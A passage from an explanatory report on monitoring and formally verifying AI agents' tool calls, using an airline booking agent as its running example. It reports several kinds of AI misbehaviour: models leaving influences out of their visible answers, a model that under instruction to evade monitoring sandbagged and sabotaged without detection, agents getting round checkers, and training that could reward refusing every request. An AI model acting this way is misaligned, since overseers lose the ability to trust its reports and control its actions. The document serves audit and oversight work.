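Which text a company keeps also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. *Lie to Me* suggests that models suppress the information, although a short answer may also leave it out for brevity. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted answer. They diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.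 A reviewer who reads only the agent's messages to the customer may therefore miss a reason that appears in its private reasoning.

#### GPT-6 Astra

A newer model can be better behaved and still harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage that internal monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests with that instruction. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

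The decline also appeared without such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model tried to infer facts about Astra's behavior, such as whether a change to the task had influenced its answer. In separate conditions, the second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing.

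In two tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer. Changing the task shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the change. In one of these tests, about a patient's opinion on a health question, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Private reasoning is therefore not always more revealing than the final answer.

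Reading the agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. OpenAI found that monitors with access to reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. If an agent writes "the customer is angry, so I'll skip the check", a reviewer has good reason to investigate. Reasoning that reveals no problem is weaker evidence, because even a flawless argument from the policy may have had no effect on the action.

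Faithfulness may also depend on how much the model needs to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into written reasoning to see whether they change what the model writes next, and according to its title, task difficulty explains differences in the effect. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs within unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. Cancelling a booking is such a task, so a company can't rely on an agent's explanation to reveal why it made a simple decision like that.

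### Training agents with trace checks

A team can also try to improve the agent's own judgement by rewarding compliant actions during training. This doesn't require faithful explanations, because the reward depends on the trace. Elkoussy and Perez use a *compliance score* that gives each rule a weight:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all rules)

Suppose a task has three rules, covering the order of calls (weight 4), the number of calls (weight 3) and exact arguments (weight 1). A run that breaks only the argument rule scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, while one that breaks only the order rule scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Partial scores let the model learn from its runs before it can complete a whole procedure correctly.

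The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 300 examples. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so the model couldn't guess the procedure from them. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from how closely the tool calls matched a reference trace.

| Test tasks | Compliance score: before | After | Correct answers: before | After |
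|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Procedures left out of training (39) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures with renamed tools (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

The comparison appears to have run without a monitor that blocked calls, so the agent's unaided compliance improved. Average tool calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1, mostly because the trained model stopped repeating calls that made no progress. The gains on renamed tools and new procedures suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of names.

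A score of 0.775 means that, on average, runs satisfied rules carrying 77.5% of the total weight. It isn't the share of runs without violations, since every run could have broken at least one rule. An agent with this score would still need a monitor before it could cancel bookings. The experiment also covers only one small model and doesn't separate the effect of the compliance score from that of the rest of the reward.

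Rewarding only correct answers wouldn't necessarily teach an agent to follow the procedure. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training or a monitor, answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. An airline agent with the same problem would cancel the right bookings without first checking whether the customer has flown.

Training an agent on trace checks can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Since refusals satisfy the rule about names in answers, training on that rule alone would reward an agent for refusing every question. An agent trained on the faulty "any reservation" rule could learn that checking RES456 is enough to cancel RES123, and its score on that rule would rise. A team that trains an agent this way should also test it on runs that people have judged against the original policy.

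## Assessing a claim that an agent has been verified

Suppose a software company offers the airline an agent that it calls "formally verified". The phrase could mean a proof about the checker's code, a check of each plan, a scan of a workflow graph or a clean record on a benchmark. An auditor can find out what it means by asking seven questions. The first is exactly what the company claims, because the other answers are of little use until the claim is precise.

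### Seven questions and the evidence to request

| Question | Evidence to request | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the proof establish? | The exact property that the tool checked, with a version in plain English | "The agent follows the policy" |
| 2. Which runs does it cover? | Any limits on the length of runs, the tools and the inputs | A list of test tasks |
| 3. What does it assume? | A list of assumptions, and for each one the alarm or test that would reveal a failure | "Nothing" |
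| 4. Who wrote the rules, and who tested them? | A table that links each policy clause to its rules, a history of corrections, and tests by people who didn't write the rules | One language model wrote both the rules and the tests |
| 5. Where do the facts come from? | The source of every predicate, with measured error rates for those that a model judges | The agent's own statements |
| 6. Does every action pass the checker? | A list of every account and tool that can change data, and the database's own log of changes | The monitor's log alone |
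| 7. What happens when the checker runs out of time? | The time limit, the default verdict and a log of time-outs | "That has never happened" |

A good answer to the first question names an action and a condition, such as "a call to cancel a reservation runs only if an earlier call showed that none of that reservation's flights have been flown". If the company can't give an answer like this, it probably has test results rather than a proof.

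A proof may cover every possible run or only runs up to a certain length. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a solver to look for conflicts in runs of at most 16 tool calls. A run that short cannot contain 21 compensation payments, so a search with this limit would never reveal that the rules lacked a cap of 20 payments.

For the third question, the auditor should look for assumptions that the system tests while it runs. Soteria, for example, compares each tool's result with the tool's contract and aborts the run if they don't match, because He and colleagues consider the plan's proof unreliable once a contract turns out to be false.

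The table of clauses and rules shows what the translators left out. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause but required a formula only for rules that govern changes to data and that a monitor can enforce on tool calls. A similar review at the airline could miss a clause about which booking details the agent may look up, because lookups don't change data. The history of corrections shows whether the team repaired its rules after seeing the test results, in which case it needs new tasks to test the repaired version.

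To check for bypasses, the auditor can try to match each cancellation in the booking database to an "allow" verdict in the monitor's log. A cancellation without a match came from an employee, another program or an agent that got around the checker.

Time-outs are easy to overlook. Solvers often find an example quickly but need much longer to show that none exists. Anand and colleagues' solving times rose significantly with the length of the runs, especially for queries without a solution. With the strict query described earlier, the slow cases are mostly compliant calls, so blocking calls on a time-out causes delays but no violations. With the lenient query, the slow cases are mostly real violations, and a monitor that allows calls on a time-out would let them through. The auditor can test how the monitor handles time-outs by setting the time limit close to zero on a test system and proposing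 a forbidden cancellation.

### How small gaps add up

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions that the policy forbids. Rules cover 80% of them, 95% of those rules are right, and the facts are right 90% of the time. If each rule applies to equally many actions and the errors are independent, the monitor stops:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 684

The other 316 go ahead, although the solver never makes a mistake. (The calculation ignores actions that the monitor stops by luck, for instance because a wrong fact happens to trigger a rule.)

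Assuming that the two kinds of error are independent has little effect on the result. Of the 800 covered actions, 40 have a wrong rule and 80 have wrong facts. If these errors never coincide, the monitor stops 680 actions, and if they coincide as often as possible, it stops 720. A larger uncertainty is whether the 90% applies to forbidden actions. Facts that are right in 90% of ordinary calls may be right in only 60% of calls that an attacker has prepared, and then the monitor would stop only 456 actions.

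A team can use the same arithmetic to decide what to improve. A better solver would leave the number of stopped actions at 684, while perfect rules alone would raise it to 720, perfect facts to 760, and full coverage to 855.

### What zero violations can show

He and colleagues report no violations for Soteria on 207 tasks, but they measured violations against their own corrected rules, which the monitor also enforced. If a rule is wrong, the monitor can allow a forbidden call, which is then counted as compliant. Under the faulty "any reservation" rule, for example, an agent could check RES456 and cancel RES123 without a violation being recorded.

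To measure violations of the intended policy, people who haven't seen the formal rules need to compare the runs with the policy text. Suppose they review 207 runs and find no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁷. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1.4%, so 1.4% is the upper bound on the violation rate at 95% confidence. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a month could break the policy in about 140 of them and still be consistent with that review.

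Only 50 of the 207 tasks concern flights, so only those are relevant to an airline. Fifty clean runs give an upper bound of 5.8%, and a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000. These figures also assume that the reviewers miss nothing and that the tasks are a random sample of what the agent will face, which benchmark tasks aren't. The auditor should also ask for the safe success rate.

### Building tests from a second reading of the policy

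Reviewers can't read thousands of runs quickly, so an auditor will want automatic tests that don't share the rule writers' mistakes. MANTRA creates such tests by having a language model interpret the same passage twice, in two different forms, and a solver compare the results.

In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, a company's hardware purchasing manual requires employees to check the inventory first and lets them order a monitor only if none is in stock. From a passage like this, the model generates a concrete request, in which a particular monitor is in stock, and writes checks for it. One check is that the agent never creates a purchase order. Separately, the model writes a small *world model*, which describes when each tool may run and what it changes. For example, the tool that assigns a warehouse worker may run only if the item is in stock.

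The solver Z3 then makes two searches:

- It looks for a run that passes every check but uses a tool when the world model forbids it. Such a run suggests that a check is missing or that the world model is too strict.
- It looks for a run that the world model allows and that fails exactly one check. Such a run suggests that this check is too strict or that the world model is too loose.

After each conflict, a language model decides which side to repair, and a program makes the edit. If conflicts remain after five rounds, the case goes to a person. An auditor could adapt this method to the airline by comparing the company's rules with a world model that someone else derived from the policy. The first search would find the run in which the agent checks RES456 but cancels RES123.

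The researchers generated 703 test cases in six domains and kept 285. They didn't resolve the remaining conflicts by hand, so the final set probably favors clauses that are easy to formalize. The published counts for airline tasks also don't fit the procedure, because 57 cases were accepted but only 49 are listed as passing the first search.

GPT-5.4 wrote both the checks and the world models, so it could have misread a passage the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected every accepted case and found no example of this, but they state that MANTRA doesn't certify compliance with the original document. Its tests are most useful for finding failures. Six models ran each task five times, and none complied very reliably. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a call the agent should have made but didn't, such as a lookup before a change.

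### How strong the published evidence is

Companies may cite research results in place of tests of their own product. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims in this field, using their survey of 38 studies. They adapted GRADE, a medical system that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each of four problems:

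- limitations of the studies, such as unreleased code or no confidence intervals
- conflicting results
- test conditions unlike real use
- too little data, such as a single study

Seven claims were rated "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. One is the claim that monitors achieve 100% conformance in closed domains, which is based on Agent-C and AgentSpec. The verifier tax got the same rating because it comes from one study on one benchmark and has no confidence interval.

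No claim was rated "High", and two were rated "Moderate". One is that none of 16 tested agents scored above 60% on Agent-SafetyBench, and the other is that language models write temporal logic with valid syntax more than 90% of the time. Neither is evidence that a checker prevents violations. The ratings are also generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues argue that benchmarks with fixed tasks and automatic scoring are closer to controlled studies, but they advise readers who disagree to lower each rating by one level, which would leave no claim above "Low".

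The survey also has gaps, which it reports. A single reviewer selected the studies and didn't keep the individual screening records. In September 2026, three of its authors repeated the search and screened the 37 papers it returned. They mostly agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.81), but only 13 of the 37 papers were among the original 38. All three judged that 11 others belonged in the survey, including ShieldAgent and GuardAgent, and 10 of these had been available before the original search. All three, including the reviewer who had made the original selection, also agreed that three studies in the survey didn't meet its criteria.

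Dantas and colleagues count only one study with a probabilistic method and call this a gap, but their survey omits ShieldAgent, which also uses one. The survey also doesn't cover companies' internal systems.

A "Very Low" rating means that an airline shouldn't expect a published percentage to hold for its own agent, not that the claim is false. Dantas and colleagues list what would strengthen the evidence, and an auditor can request much of it from a vendor: the rules and test code, fixed model versions, repeated runs with confidence intervals, and tests in conditions close to actual use.

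### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than tool calls. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They consider tests alone insufficient because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also become outdated when conditions change, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave differently.

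The proposal has three parts. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model has to include every future effect relevant to the specification.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related case in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). Omohundro has since argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses.

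In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification ruled out certain bugs in the code, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

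He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He writes that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers also lack the detailed measurements needed to start such a simulation. He expects AI to help write proofs but not, in the near term, to help build accurate models. Finally, even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of the customer is the one the proof describes.

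#### Replies and counter-replies

Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson overstates his opponents' claim, because the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does allow for upper bounds on the probability of harm as well as absolute proofs.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that every guarantee is relative to a model but argues that the model can be useful without being exact. If it correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the exact temperature. For viruses, she suggests rejecting any sequence that codes for a protein that could help the virus enter a human cell. This test wouldn't require simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

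Omohundro gives a simpler answer on DNA in a comment on Ammann's post. He writes that a biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse everything else. People would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. This is much more feasible than proving that the machine can do no harm, but the guarantee is much narrower.

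In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write formally verified software but said this couldn't replace work on AI safety. Replying to Ammann, he complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter considered this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and several projects had only recently received funding.

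Hatfield-Dodds seems right about the gap between the two kinds of domain. Ammann herself says the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify what is safe, and recommends it for problems such as controlling power grids. Dickson's argument is strongest against proofs about people's bodies and beliefs, and weaker against narrow limits on what a machine may do, because those limits may not require a detailed simulation.

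#### What checks on tool calls need

A monitor for tool calls resembles Omohundro's list of approved sequences. Proving the statement "no cancellation runs without a check of the same reservation" doesn't require a model of the physical world, because the statement concerns recorded calls and results, which are symbols. It also doesn't require a proof about the language model's internal workings, which Ammann says her approach doesn't attempt either. An airline can therefore use such a monitor whichever side is right about more ambitious guarantees.

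Checking an agent's actions against a written policy needs some of what Dalrymple and colleagues ask for, on a smaller scale. The rules have to be explicit enough for outsiders to audit, and the monitor has to handle unknown facts cautiously, as the strict query does.

Dickson's point about the machine in front of the customer also applies to software. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the airline can't see whether the checker there is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to link a proof to a particular system. The airline could also run the checker on its own servers and give only the checker permission to cancel bookings.

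A claim about outcomes, such as "no passenger will lose a ticket by mistake", again requires a world model. Whether it is true depends on whether the booking record is up to date, whether the person in the chat is the passenger, and whether she understood what she was confirming. A proof about tool calls can't establish any of these, so the company would also have to measure how often passengers lose tickets by mistake.
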